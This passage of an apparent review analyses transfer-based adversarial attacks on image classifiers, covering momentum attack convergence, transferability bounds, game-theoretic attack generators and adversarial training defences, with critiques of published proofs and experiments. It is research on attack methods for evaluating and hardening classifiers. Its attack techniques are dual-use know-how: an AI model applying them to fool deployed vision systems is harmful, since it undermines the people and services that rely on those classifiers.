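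Long, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, point to earlier counterexamples of this kind and note that MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM have no convergence analysis. They also object to the constant momentum factor, because many convergence proofs require the factor to rise or fall steadily during the run. Their attack, AdaMSI-FGM, replaces the sign function with a scaling that depends on past gradients:

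$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big\{ x_t + \alpha_t \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} + \beta_t (x_t - x_{t-1}) \Big\}, \qquad v_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} g_j^2$$

Here g_t is the current gradient, and the squares, root and division apply to each pixel value separately. In practice, the attack adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The momentum factor β_t adjusts to the sizes of the last two gradients. If v_t included only the current gradient, the fraction would equal that gradient's sign, so the sign step is a special case that ignores earlier gradients.

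Long and colleagues prove that the surrogate's loss, averaged over T steps, falls short of the best possible loss by at most a constant divided by √T, so quadrupling the number of steps halves this bound. But the constant includes a term proportional to the number of pixel values, so the bound may be too loose to matter in a ten-step attack. The theorem also requires the step size to shrink over time, whereas the experiments kept it fixed.

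Long and colleagues found that AdaMSI-FGM transferred better than MI-FGSM on six of 12 pairs of a surrogate and a target without adversarial training, worse on five and equally well on one. It did better on all 12 pairs with an adversarially trained target, by 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points. On the surrogates, it succeeded slightly less often than MI-FGSM in all four cases, although the guarantee concerns the surrogate.

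*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* proposes a similar attack, AdaMI, which scales each step by a running average of the squared momentum. The paper proves a comparable bound for the average of all the images produced during the run, but the attack submits the last image, which the bound doesn't cover.

With a ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a limit of 8/255, AdaMI beat MI-FGSM on all seven other networks, by 0.4 to 4.3 points and by 1.9 on average, but convergence may not be the reason. The researchers chose one of AdaMI's settings by searching for good transfer and low visibility, and a standard measure of visible change to the images rose from 30.3 to 34.6. A related version that scales by past gradients, which the paper treats as equally convergent, did worse than MI-FGSM on four of the seven networks. NCS, a slower momentum attack that still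 uses the sign function, fooled Inception v3 62.8% of the time, and AdaMI 38.4%.

Both proofs assume that the loss is concave in the image, meaning that it curves downwards like a dome. The AdaMI paper argues that this is reasonable because the allowed region is small and a successful attack raises the loss. But a loss can rise without being concave. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier curves upwards like a bowl, and so does that of a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, within any region where the same units stay active. Under a per-pixel limit, a bowl-shaped function reaches its maximum at a corner, where every pixel value changes by the full amount. Sign steps of the usual size reach a corner if their signs never change, so they may suit such a loss better than the theory suggests.

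Even a proof that an attack converges would not guarantee that it transfers. In the two-class example, FGSM already reaches the highest surrogate loss that the perturbation limit allows, and the target still classifies the input correctly.

### A bound for one surrogate and one target

*TRS* (2021) addresses transfer itself. It presents a way to train several models so that they share few adversarial examples, and it derives lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer. An example counts as transferring if both models classify the original correctly and the attack then fools both. For a targeted attack with an L2 limit of ε, the lower bound is

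$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-a) - (\eta_F + \eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+a) + c_F(1-a)}{c_G + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-a)}{c_G + \varepsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

F is the surrogate model and G is the target model. The attack fails on F with probability at most a, and η is each model's error rate on clean images. S is the lowest cosine similarity between the gradients of F and G over all inputs and labels.

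The terms c_F and c_G describe how the attack changes each model's loss. For each image, the theorem takes the model's lowest loss across all labels after the attack, subtracts its original loss for the label the attacker wants, and divides by the size of the gradient. The largest of these values for the surrogate is c_F, and the smallest for the target is c_G. Both terms also include an allowance for the loss's curvature, which raises c_F and lowers c_G, so the theorem assumes a limit on the curvature of both models' losses.

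The bound rises with S, which matches the idea that aligned gradients help transfer. But it is very weak. If the attack always fools the surrogate and neither model ever errs on clean images, it simplifies to

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge \frac{c_G - c_F - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}}{c_G + \varepsilon}$$

The proof needs the denominator to be positive. If the surrogate and the target are the same network, S is 1 and every example that fools the surrogate must transfer. But c_G is the minimum and c_F the maximum of the same quantity, so c_G can't be larger than c_F, and the formula's lower bound on the probability of transfer is at most zero.

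For different networks, c_F can't be below −ε, and c_G is almost always zero or less. The bound can then be positive only if S is above 0.5, so the gradients must be well aligned on every possible input. Liu and colleagues measured gradients that were nearly perpendicular, so the theorem can't explain the transfer that researchers see between ImageNet networks.

The upper bound is more useful to a defender:

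$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\Big) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ is each model's average loss on clean data, B is the largest gradient size and β is the limit on curvature. S̄ is the highest gradient similarity on any input, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen label on a clean image. The bound holds only if ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive. The factor in brackets rises only from 1.71 for perpendicular gradients to 2 for identical ones, so gradient similarity has a limited effect on the bound unless the denominator is already close to zero.

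*TRS* argues that perpendicular gradients aren't enough to prevent transfer and that the models must also be smooth. Two models can have decision boundaries very close together even if their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. In a test on MNIST, an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients classified none of the images correctly under a 50-step white-box attack with a limit of 0.1. An ensemble also trained for smoothness classified 93.0% correctly. Smoothness probably also protects each model individually, so this test doesn't isolate the effect on transfer.

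A defender who trains all the models can estimate the quantities in these bounds, but an attacker without queries can't measure the target's error rate, curvature or gradients. The attacker could measure these on other networks, but would then have to assume that the target is similar.

### A bound for ensembles

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single target with a probability distribution over models. In the paper's main setting, the target's parameters come from the same distribution as each surrogate's. The attacker wants an example with a high average loss over this distribution, but can only maximise the average loss over N surrogates.

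Their transferability error, TE, is the difference between the average loss of the best possible example and that of the example the attacker found. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

$$\mathrm{TE} \le 4R_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma M^2}{N} \ln \frac{2^{2+1/\gamma} H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}$$

where M is the largest possible loss and α is any number above 1. The complexity term R_N measures how closely the surrogates' losses on some input can match a random pattern of plus and minus signs. H measures how much the surrogates depend on each other, and equals 1 if they are independent. This is an advance on the usual analogy with training data, since it allows for surrogates that aren't independent. The bound falls as N grows, which agrees with experiments on ensembles.

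The bound is far from a practical guarantee. In the best case, with fully independent surrogates, no complexity term and 95% confidence, it is about M × √(91.4/N), where N is the number of surrogates. Since the error can never exceed M, the bound provides no information until the ensemble has 92 models. Reducing it to a tenth of M takes more than 9,000. The largest ensemble in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* had 64 models, and they were not independent.

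Even a small error wouldn't guarantee success, because it only means that the adversarial example is close to the best available. If the target is equally likely to be either of the two classifiers described earlier, even a perfect attack succeeds at most half the time, because no adversarial example within the limit fools both. The bound also applies to an average over models, while a worst-case guarantee would apply to every model in a hypothesis class.

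A higher average loss also doesn't always mean a higher success rate. Yao and colleagues show that for a squared-error loss, the average loss equals the loss of the models' average prediction, which they call vulnerability, plus the variance of the models' predictions, which they call diversity. Suppose the correct output is 1 and a negative output counts as an error. If every model outputs −0.1, the attack fools them all, with an average loss of 1.21. If half output −1.5 and the rest output 1, the average loss is 3.13, but the attack fools only half.

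Yao and colleagues recommend using more surrogates, making them more diverse and, if the attack overfits, simplifying them. They trained 54 small networks on each of three image datasets and used them to attack a ResNet-18. Success rose as they used more surrogates at once, up to 18. The variance of the predictions, their measure of diversity, was about ten times smaller than the loss in one set of tests and, on one dataset, about a hundred times smaller in another. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the advice to use more models than to this measure of diversity.

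An attacker can examine their own surrogates but can't check whether the target comes from the same distribution. Yao and colleagues discuss an extension for targets from a different distribution, but the attacker would still need to know how the two distributions relate.

### Bounds based on flatness

The best-known attacks that search for flat regions of the loss were published without a theory of why flatness should help transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced MEF, both list this as a limitation.

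Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, tried to supply it. If r is the perturbation and D is the target's loss minus the surrogate's, they prove that for small perturbations

$$\begin{aligned} \mathbb{E}\big[D(x+r)^2\big] \le{} & \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2 + C\|r\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big] \\ & + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|r\|^2\|\nabla \log F(x+r)\|^2\big] \\ & + 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|r\|^2 \sum_i \big|\partial_i^2 \log F(x+r)\big|\Big] \end{aligned}$$

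F is the surrogate's probability for the true class, and C is at most 1. The first line measures how much the two models differ on clean images. The second line measures the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example, and the third its curvature. A flat example makes the last two lines small but doesn't affect the first. Fan and colleagues conclude that flatness alone doesn't guarantee better transfer.

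The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The probability density of natural images has an upper limit.
2. The slope of that density also has an upper limit.
3. Adversarial examples are no more likely to occur naturally than the originals.
4. The surrogate's loss on an adversarial example is at least as high as the target's.
5. The surrogate is a ResNet-like network of linear layers and ReLUs.

The attacker controls only the fifth requirement, although the third and fourth plausibly hold for most attacks. The requirement that the perturbation be small is harder to meet. At the usual limit of 16/255, a perturbation that changes all 150,528 pixel values by the full amount has a squared length of almost 600, which multiplies the slope and curvature terms.

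Fan and colleagues then make an error when they use the bound to derive a minimum for the target's loss. They claim that the square of the target's loss is at least the square of the surrogate's loss minus K, the right-hand side of the bound. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 4, the target's loss is 1 and K is exactly the squared difference, 9. The claim would require the target's squared loss to be at least 16 − 9 = 7, but it is 1. A valid minimum for the target's loss on a single image is the surrogate's loss minus the square root of the bound on the squared difference for that image, which here gives 4 − 3 = 1. The error doesn't affect their point about flatness, but it weakens the claim that TPA, the attack they built on the theory, is "theoretically provable".

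*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also derives a bound that depends on both flatness and the discrepancy between models, and uses it to justify an attack that seeks flat regions on several deliberately different surrogates. Diverse surrogates may make it more likely that one resembles the target, but an attacker who has never queried the target can't measure how much the surrogates differ from it.

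Fan and colleagues argue that the difference between models is usually small, since both classify natural images well and the attacker can train the surrogate further on those images. But an attacker without queries can't check how the target behaves. At most, they can leave some of their own models out when creating the adversarial example, then test it on those models. The result estimates how well the example transfers to similar models, and it applies to the target only if the target resembles them.

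## Can game theory supply a guarantee?

An attacker who doesn't know the target model could still have a guarantee if their attack worked on every model the target could be. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Avishek Joey Bose, Gauthier Gidel and colleagues look for such attacks. They object that earlier query-free attacks rest on "empirical observations (e.g., that momentum helps)" and lack a principled guarantee of transfer. They treat the attack as a game against an opponent who can choose the target model after seeing the attack.

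### The rules of the game

One player is a generator g. It takes an image x, its label y and a random number z, and returns an altered image within the perturbation limit. The other player chooses a classifier f from the hypothesis class 𝓕, the set of models to which the attacker assumes the target belongs. The generator tries to make the classifier's expected loss as high as possible, and the classifier tries to make it as low as possible:

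$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}_\varepsilon} \; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,z)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, 𝒢_ε is the set of generators that respect the limit, and 𝔼 averages over the images and the random number. The generator commits to its strategy first, and the classifier can then adapt to the adversarial examples it produces. In an ordinary transfer attack, the surrogate stays fixed, so the attack can exploit the surrogate's quirks.

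The random number lets the generator alter the same image in different ways. This helps, for example, with the two linear classifiers from the previous section, which have weights (3, 1) and (1, −3). The attacker could move the point (2, 0) by up to 1.6 in each value, and no single altered point fooled both classifiers. But (0.4, −1.6) fools the first and (0.4, 1.6) fools the second, so a generator that picks one of these points at random, with equal probability, fools each classifier half the time. If the target must be one of these two classifiers, the attacker has a guaranteed success rate of 50% on that input.

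Real targets also classify ordinary images well, so the opponent shouldn't be free to choose a classifier that resists the attack but fails on clean data. Bose and colleagues therefore add a second term to the expected loss:

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

This is the classifier's loss on the attacker's unaltered reference data, multiplied by a weight λ. They found that the strongest attacks required a nonzero λ.

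### What the best generator guarantees

Let V be the value of the game without the second term, that is, the expected loss when both players play optimally. Since the opponent chooses the classifier with the lowest loss, every classifier in 𝓕 has an expected loss of at least V on the best generator's examples. The guarantee consists only of this lower bound, which follows from the definition of a minimum and so holds for any hypothesis class, provided that the attacker has found the best generator and the target belongs to the class.

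With the clean-data term, the guaranteed minimum loss under attack is higher for more accurate targets. If the value of the extended game is V_λ, a target with a clean loss of c has an expected loss of at least V_λ − λc under attack. For example, if V_λ = 1 and λ = 1, a target with a clean loss of 0.1 has an expected loss of at least 0.9 under attack.

The paper's main theorem, Proposition 1, concerns the order of play. Moving second is usually an advantage, because the second player can respond to what the first has done. If the classifier moved first, the generator could attack it with full knowledge, so the expected loss would be at least as high as V. Proposition 1 proves that the two values are equal under four conditions:

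1. The loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is.
2. The distance that defines the perturbation limit is convex, which is true of the usual limits.
3. The generator can be any function that respects the limit (strictly, any measurable one).
4. The hypothesis class is convex, so averaging the outputs of any two classifiers in it gives another classifier in it.

Under these conditions, an attacker who knows only which class of classifiers the target belongs to can guarantee as much loss as a white-box attacker could inflict on the most robust classifier in that class. In the worst case, therefore, lack of access to the target does not reduce the loss an attacker can inflict.

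The proof replaces the generator with the distribution of adversarial examples it produces. The expected loss is an average over that distribution, so it is linear in the distribution and convex in the classifier. The generator can mix any two strategies by using z to choose between them at random, which makes the set of available distributions convex. Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem then gives the result.

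Two NeurIPS reviewers of *Adversarial Example Games* rejected this step because the loss isn't concave in the generator itself. They were right about the concavity, but the loss depends on the generator only through the distribution of its examples, so optimising over generators gives the same value as optimising over distributions. Their doubts about applying the theorem to deep networks are more serious.

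### The linear case

Proposition 2 solves the game for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and classifiers that compute a weighted sum w·x. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Within a limit of ε per value, the most harmful change lowers y w·x by ε times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. The most robust classifier w* therefore minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + \exp(-y\, w \cdot x + \varepsilon \|w\|_1)\big)\Big]$$

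and, if none of its weights is zero, the best generator is

$$g^*(x, y) = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*)$$

This is FGSM computed on w*. For linear classifiers, then, the game keeps the simplest attack and changes only the surrogate, which becomes the most robust model in the hypothesis class instead of whichever one the attacker happened to train. The generator needs no randomness here. It shifts all inputs of a class by the same amount, which moves the averages of the two classes towards the decision boundary.

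Consider all linear classifiers and the data from the previous section, with one class at (2, 0), the other at (−2, 0), and both equally common. For both points y w·x equals 2w₁, so the loss under the worst attack is

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-2w_1 + \varepsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)\big)\Big)$$

Any weight on the second value only helps the attacker, so the best classifier sets w₂ to zero. If w₁ is positive, the exponent is then −(2 − ε)w₁, and the losses are as follows:

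| Perturbation limit ε | Loss with weights (10, 0) | Loss with weights (100, 0) | Floor for all linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.018 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.313 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

For any ε below 2, a classifier that uses only the first value labels every altered point correctly, and increasing the weight on that value brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the floor is zero. At ε = 2, the attacker can move both classes to (0, 0), where no classifier can tell them apart. The best a classifier can do then is give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. A larger ε doesn't raise the floor further, because a classifier whose weights are all zero always has this loss.

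In the two-classifier example, where the limit was 1.6, the attacker had a guaranteed success rate of 50% when the target was one of two known classifiers. The guarantee disappears once the target can be any linear classifier, because a third classifier is robust, though it may have nothing to do with the actual target. Either of the original two is still easy to fool for someone who knows its weights.

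The example also reveals two gaps in the theory. First, when ε is below 2, the game has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), although Bose and colleagues infer from Proposition 1 that it does. The classifier can always do slightly better by increasing its weights. The two orders of play still give the same value. Second, the formula for g* depends on the condition that no weight is zero. When ε is above 2, the best weights are all zero, and the formula would leave the image unchanged if we took the sign of zero to be zero.

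### Loss is not success

A lower bound on the average loss doesn't guarantee a success rate, because very high losses in some cases can raise the average even if the attack fails in all the others. The averages over models in the previous section have the same problem.

The floor can be positive even when a classifier makes no errors. In the example at ε = 1.6, restricting the class to linear classifiers whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 raises the floor from 0 to 0.513. The classifier with weights (1, 0) has exactly that loss but labels every altered point correctly. Its loss is above 0 only because the limit on the weights reduces its confidence.

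A classifier that gives each of K classes the same probability has a loss of log K on every input, whatever the attacker does. If the hypothesis class includes such a classifier, the floor can't exceed log K, which is 0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Most architectures can represent one by setting the weights of the last layer to zero. Attacks on a single ordinary network can push the loss much higher, but no attack can guarantee a loss above log K against every classifier in the hypothesis class.

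### Attacks as entropy

If 𝓕 contains every possible function, the opponent's best reply is known. The classifier should output the true probability of each label given the altered image x′, and its expected loss is then the conditional entropy, a standard measure of the remaining uncertainty about the label:

$$V = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}_\varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\sum_{y} p_g(y \mid x') \log p_g(y \mid x')\Big]$$

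where p_g is the distribution of altered images and labels that the generator produces. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which the entropy needs.) The best generator makes the original label as hard as possible to infer from the altered image. In a blog post about *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose calls this "an attack on the data distribution itself".

For a restricted class of classifiers 𝓕, Bose and colleagues define the 𝓕-entropy as the lowest expected cross-entropy that any classifier in the class can achieve on the altered data. Proposition 3 states that enlarging 𝓕 can never increase the 𝓕-entropy, since the opponent has more classifiers to choose from. An attacker who assumes less about the target must allow for a larger class, so the minimum loss the attacker can guarantee is the same or lower.

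They illustrated this with points arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The best attack against linear classifiers moved every point of a class in the same direction by the same distance. The best attack against classifiers with polynomial features, which allow curved boundaries, pushed the corners of the crescents closer together. The 𝓕-entropy was lower for the more flexible classifiers.

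Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, show how to calculate the floor when the target can be any function and the data consist of a finite set of points from two classes. They link two points from opposite classes if the attacker could move both to the same place. At that place, the probabilities a classifier gives to the two labels add up to 1. If q_v is the lowest probability of the correct label that the attacker can force at point v, the q values of two linked points therefore can't add up to more than 1. The floor is the solution of

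$$\min_{q} \; -\sum_v p_v \log q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_v \le 1, \quad q_u + q_v \le 1 \text{ for linked } u, v$$

where p_v is how often point v occurs. With classes at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), there is no link for ε below 2, so both q values can be 1 and the floor is zero. At ε = 2 the points become linked, the best choice is ½ for each, and the floor jumps to log 2. The result is the same as for linear classifiers, so allowing more complicated classifiers doesn't lower the floor in this example.

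Two photographs are linked only if they differ by no more than 2ε in every pixel value, which at the usual ImageNet limit of ε = 16 means at most 32 in each of 150,528 values. Ordinary photographs of different things will hardly ever be that similar, so the floor over all functions should be zero or very close to it. Some function could then classify the altered images correctly, so the errors that transfer attacks cause must come from limitations of the networks people actually train.

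Other work calculates a lower bound on the error rate directly, which is closer to what an attacker wants. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses the cost of moving one class's distribution onto the other's to derive the lowest error rate any classifier can have under attack. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) obtains bounds that depend only on the geometry of the classes. But any bound that applies to all classifiers must be zero when a perfectly robust classifier exists, even if nobody knows how to train it.

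### Why networks don't fit the theorem

A useful guarantee needs a hypothesis class that contains no robust classifier. Networks trained in the ordinary way on images may well form such a class, since white-box attacks fool nearly all of them. However, the class isn't convex. For example, averaging the outputs of two networks with 100 hidden units each generally takes a network with 200, which has a different architecture. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't apply, and the loss that a query-free attacker can guarantee may be lower than the loss a white-box attacker could inflict on the most robust network in the class.

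Bose and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the result for neural networks. They argue that networks are still good candidates for approximating the equilibrium, because they can approximate any function and a set of networks is "almost convex". But a class that can approximate any function can also approximate a robust classifier, which pushes the floor towards zero and undermines the guarantee. The clean-data term doesn't prevent this, because a robust classifier can also be accurate on clean data, as the one with weights (100, 0) is in the linear example.

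An attacker also has to find the best generator, and Bose and colleagues leave open whether gradient-based training converges to an equilibrium when both sides are neural networks. The attacker cannot work out the guaranteed minimum loss from the training run either. The run gives the loss of only one representative classifier, and another classifier in the class might have a much lower loss on the same examples. The observed loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss the generator guarantees, but the attacker needs a lower bound.

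### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In practice, the generator is a network that encodes the image, draws one of K categories at random, where K is the number of classes, and decodes the result into a perturbation. According to Bose's blog post about *Adversarial Example Games*, the random category may act as the wrong label that the attack aims for. The generator and the representative classifier train at the same time, with opposite goals. Adding a second, pretrained classifier that stays fixed made training more stable. After training, the generator produces each adversarial example in a single pass, without computing gradients.

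The experiments used MNIST with a limit of 0.3 and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, with a limit of about 8/255. In the first experiment, the attacker knew the target's architecture, but the surrogate and the targets were trained on different random parts of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the generator's examples succeeded 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the diverse inputs method (DIM) and 56.8% for momentum alone. On MNIST, the generator and DIM tied at 89.5%.

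Bose and colleagues ran DIM on top of momentum. DIM's random resizing and padding, which researchers found by experiment, raised success by 27 percentage points over momentum alone. The game-theoretic attack did 3 points better than DIM and momentum combined.

When both sides had the full training set, momentum had a success rate of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and the generator 98.5%. Compared with the first experiment, this suggests that momentum relied heavily on shared training data and the generator much less so. This is probably the best argument for the generator, since a real attacker is unlikely to have the target's training set. However, the networks in the first experiment also had less data to learn from, which may have contributed to the difference.

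When the target's architecture differed from the surrogate's, the results depended strongly on the surrogate. These figures come from the version of the paper that the reviewers saw, averaged over the four CIFAR-10 architectures other than the surrogate's own:

| Surrogate | Momentum | DIM | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 59.3% | 66.5% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 72.3% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
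| Wide ResNet | 83.6% | 86.7% | 72.3% |

The generator was clearly better than DIM with a DenseNet-121, about equal with a ResNet-18 and clearly worse with a Wide ResNet. In the worst case, examples from a Wide ResNet fooled VGG-16 only 40.8% of the time, compared with 75.4% for DIM. Bose and colleagues suspected that DenseNet-121 did well because it represents a larger hypothesis class. That would be odd in theory, because a larger class has a lower guaranteed minimum success rate, but a larger class might still help in practice because it is more likely to include the target.

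In the same version, the generator did poorly against CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples from several other models. They misclassified 15.2% to 23.0% of its examples, compared with 12.8% to 21.5% of clean images. The generator was the strongest attack against a network trained with standard adversarial training, which misclassified 18.7% of the generator's examples, 17.2% of the momentum attack's and 12.9% of clean images.

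The final version of *Adversarial Example Games* reports much better results, with an average relative improvement over earlier attacks of 29.9% against undefended models and 47.2% against robust ones. Because these figures are relative, a 47.2% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to about 29%. In that version, adversarially training the representative classifier helped the attack most. This agrees with the theory, in which the generator's ideal opponent is the most robust classifier in the class.

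### Were the comparisons fair?

The earlier attacks used the settings from their original papers, mostly tuned on ImageNet. These settings seem to have ruined the translation-invariant method (TIM), which Bose and colleagues applied on top of DIM. The combination succeeded only 9.1% of the time in the first CIFAR-10 experiment, close to the error rate on clean images. DIM alone reached 84.0%, so adding TIM's blur must have destroyed the attack. The original blur covers 15 × 15 pixels, a small part of an ImageNet photograph but almost half the width of a CIFAR-10 picture. This comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well TIM would work with suitable settings.

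Bose and colleagues gave every iterative attack 100 steps instead of the usual ten or twenty, and report that most of these attacks benefited. But momentum attacks often transfer worse after many steps, as earlier sections described, so they might have done better with fewer.

More importantly, one reviewer of *Adversarial Example Games* pointed out that the experiments didn't show the game to be better than training several models and attacking them all together. The generator's opponent keeps changing during training, so the generator learns from a long series of classifiers as well as the fixed pretrained one, while the earlier attacks had a single surrogate. Ensembles alone can raise success by about 20 percentage points, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the generator's success comes from the game.

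The same reviewer said the method takes a lot of computation, and another asked why the experiments didn't include ImageNet, the usual test for transfer attacks. The attacker has to train a generator and a classifier against each other instead of downloading a pretrained surrogate, and an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 picture. The final version of *Adversarial Example Games* still has no ImageNet results. In its summary of the reviews, the conference praised the theory but noted that the experiments didn't always show an advantage over existing attacks.

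### A guaranteed error rate

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) removed two of the main restrictions on the theory. Its theorem applies to any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. This includes the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. The theorem also doesn't require the hypothesis class to be convex.

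They explain the idea with objects on a line. All objects of class A are at 0, while half the objects of class B are at −1 and half at 1. The classes are equally common, and the attacker can move each object by at most 1. One classifier assigns everything to the left of −½ to class B, and the other assigns everything to the right of ½ to class B. The attacker always moves class B objects to 0, where both classifiers mistake them for class A. Class A objects are harder to disguise, because moving them to 1 fools only the second classifier and moving them to −1 fools only the first.

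| What the attacker does with class A | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| Knows the classifier and moves class A accordingly | 100% |
| Doesn't know it and always moves class A to 1 | 50% |
| Doesn't know it and moves class A to 1 or −1 at random | 75% |

Even with the best strategy, an attacker who doesn't know the classifier causes an error rate 25 percentage points lower here than one who does. Proposition 1 of *Adversarial Example Games* rules out such a gap, but it doesn't apply because a set of two classifiers isn't convex. Meunier and colleagues close the gap by allowing the defender to choose randomly too. If the defender uses each classifier half the time, even an attacker who knows these probabilities can cause an error rate of at most 75%.

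Meunier and colleagues prove that the two values are always equal when both sides may randomise. They also show that a query-free attacker can guarantee the same error rate whether the target is a single classifier or a random mixture. So for every network architecture, there is a best query-free attack that guarantees a minimum error rate on every network of that architecture, counting any mistakes the network would have made without an attack. This is much closer to the guarantee an attacker wants than a lower bound on cross-entropy. They also criticise the earlier theory for relying on convex losses, because other researchers have proved that no convex loss is a good substitute for the 0–1 loss under attack.

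But the theorem doesn't give the size of this minimum. If the architecture can represent a robust classifier, the guaranteed error rate may be close to zero, just as the floor on the loss was. Computing the strongest attack against a given mixture is also usually NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

Meunier and colleagues used their result to build a defence and didn't test a query-free attack. They trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with full access to the networks, limiting perturbations to 8/255. Under attack, the mixtures were over one percentage point more accurate than a single adversarially trained network. Solving the game approximately took a lot of computation even on these small images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four, and the researchers considered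 the experiments too computationally demanding to support precise conclusions.

### Games with a finite list of players

The game becomes much easier if both sides choose from a short list. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, had already used this idea to attack a known set of classifiers. Their method builds on multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm for zero-sum games:

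1. Give every classifier the same weight.
2. Find the perturbation that does best against the weighted set.
3. Increase the relative weight of the classifiers that resisted it, and repeat from step 2.
4. Choose at random among the perturbations found along the way.

If the attacker can solve step 2 well, the random choice approaches the best worst-case result against the set. An ordinary ensemble attack gives each surrogate a fixed weight and produces one perturbation, which may fail completely on one of the models. For the two linear classifiers with weights (3, 1) and (1, −3), the algorithm would instead find the random attack that fools each classifier half the time. The guarantee covers only the classifiers in the set, so an attacker without queries would still have to hope that the target resembles them.

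*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) replaces the infinite sets of classifiers and perturbations with a finite selection of state-of-the-art defences and attacks, and enters the result of every pairing in a table. Linear programming can then find the equilibrium in polynomial time. This avoids the convergence problem of training two networks against each other, but neither player's guarantee extends to an attack or defence missing from the table.

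Assuming a simple decision boundary can also make the game solvable. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) studies attackers and defenders who both add something to the input. If the boundary is linear near each input, a one-step gradient attack and randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise, form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker's payoff then depends on the classification boundaries, and the best defence may classify anywhere from none to all of the inputs correctly. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS noted that the experiments covered only a few classes of MNIST and that the case for some of the assumptions was unconvincing.

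## How do these attacks fare against defended and deployed systems?

Most targets in the earlier experiments were ordinary networks that researchers ran themselves. A defender can train a network to resist altered images or can clean each image before classifying it, and companies deploy models whose architecture and training data outsiders don't know. Transfer attacks become much less effective against some of these systems but lose surprisingly little effectiveness against others.

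### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Adversarial training looks for a network h whose loss stays low even on the worst alteration of each image:

$$\min_{h} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_h(x', y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation requires an attack on the network at every training step, so early versions for ImageNet used a one-step attack to save compute. Tramèr and colleagues showed that training can then reach a low loss in two ways. The network may become robust, or its loss may curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there points in a useless direction. In the second case, called gradient masking, the one-step attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

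An adversarially trained Inception v3 showed clear signs of gradient masking. With perturbations limited to 16/256, a one-step attack computed on the network itself produced an error rate of 26.6%. The same attack computed on other networks produced 35.2% to 36.3%, so an attacker without access did better than one with full access. When the attacker with full access took a small random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

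Ensemble adversarial training counters masking by taking some of the training examples from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. Half the images in each batch are adversarial, and their source rotates between the network in training and the fixed ones. Training can't weaken the examples from a fixed network, so masking no longer helps. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, those from a fixed network roughly approximate the worst case for the network in training.

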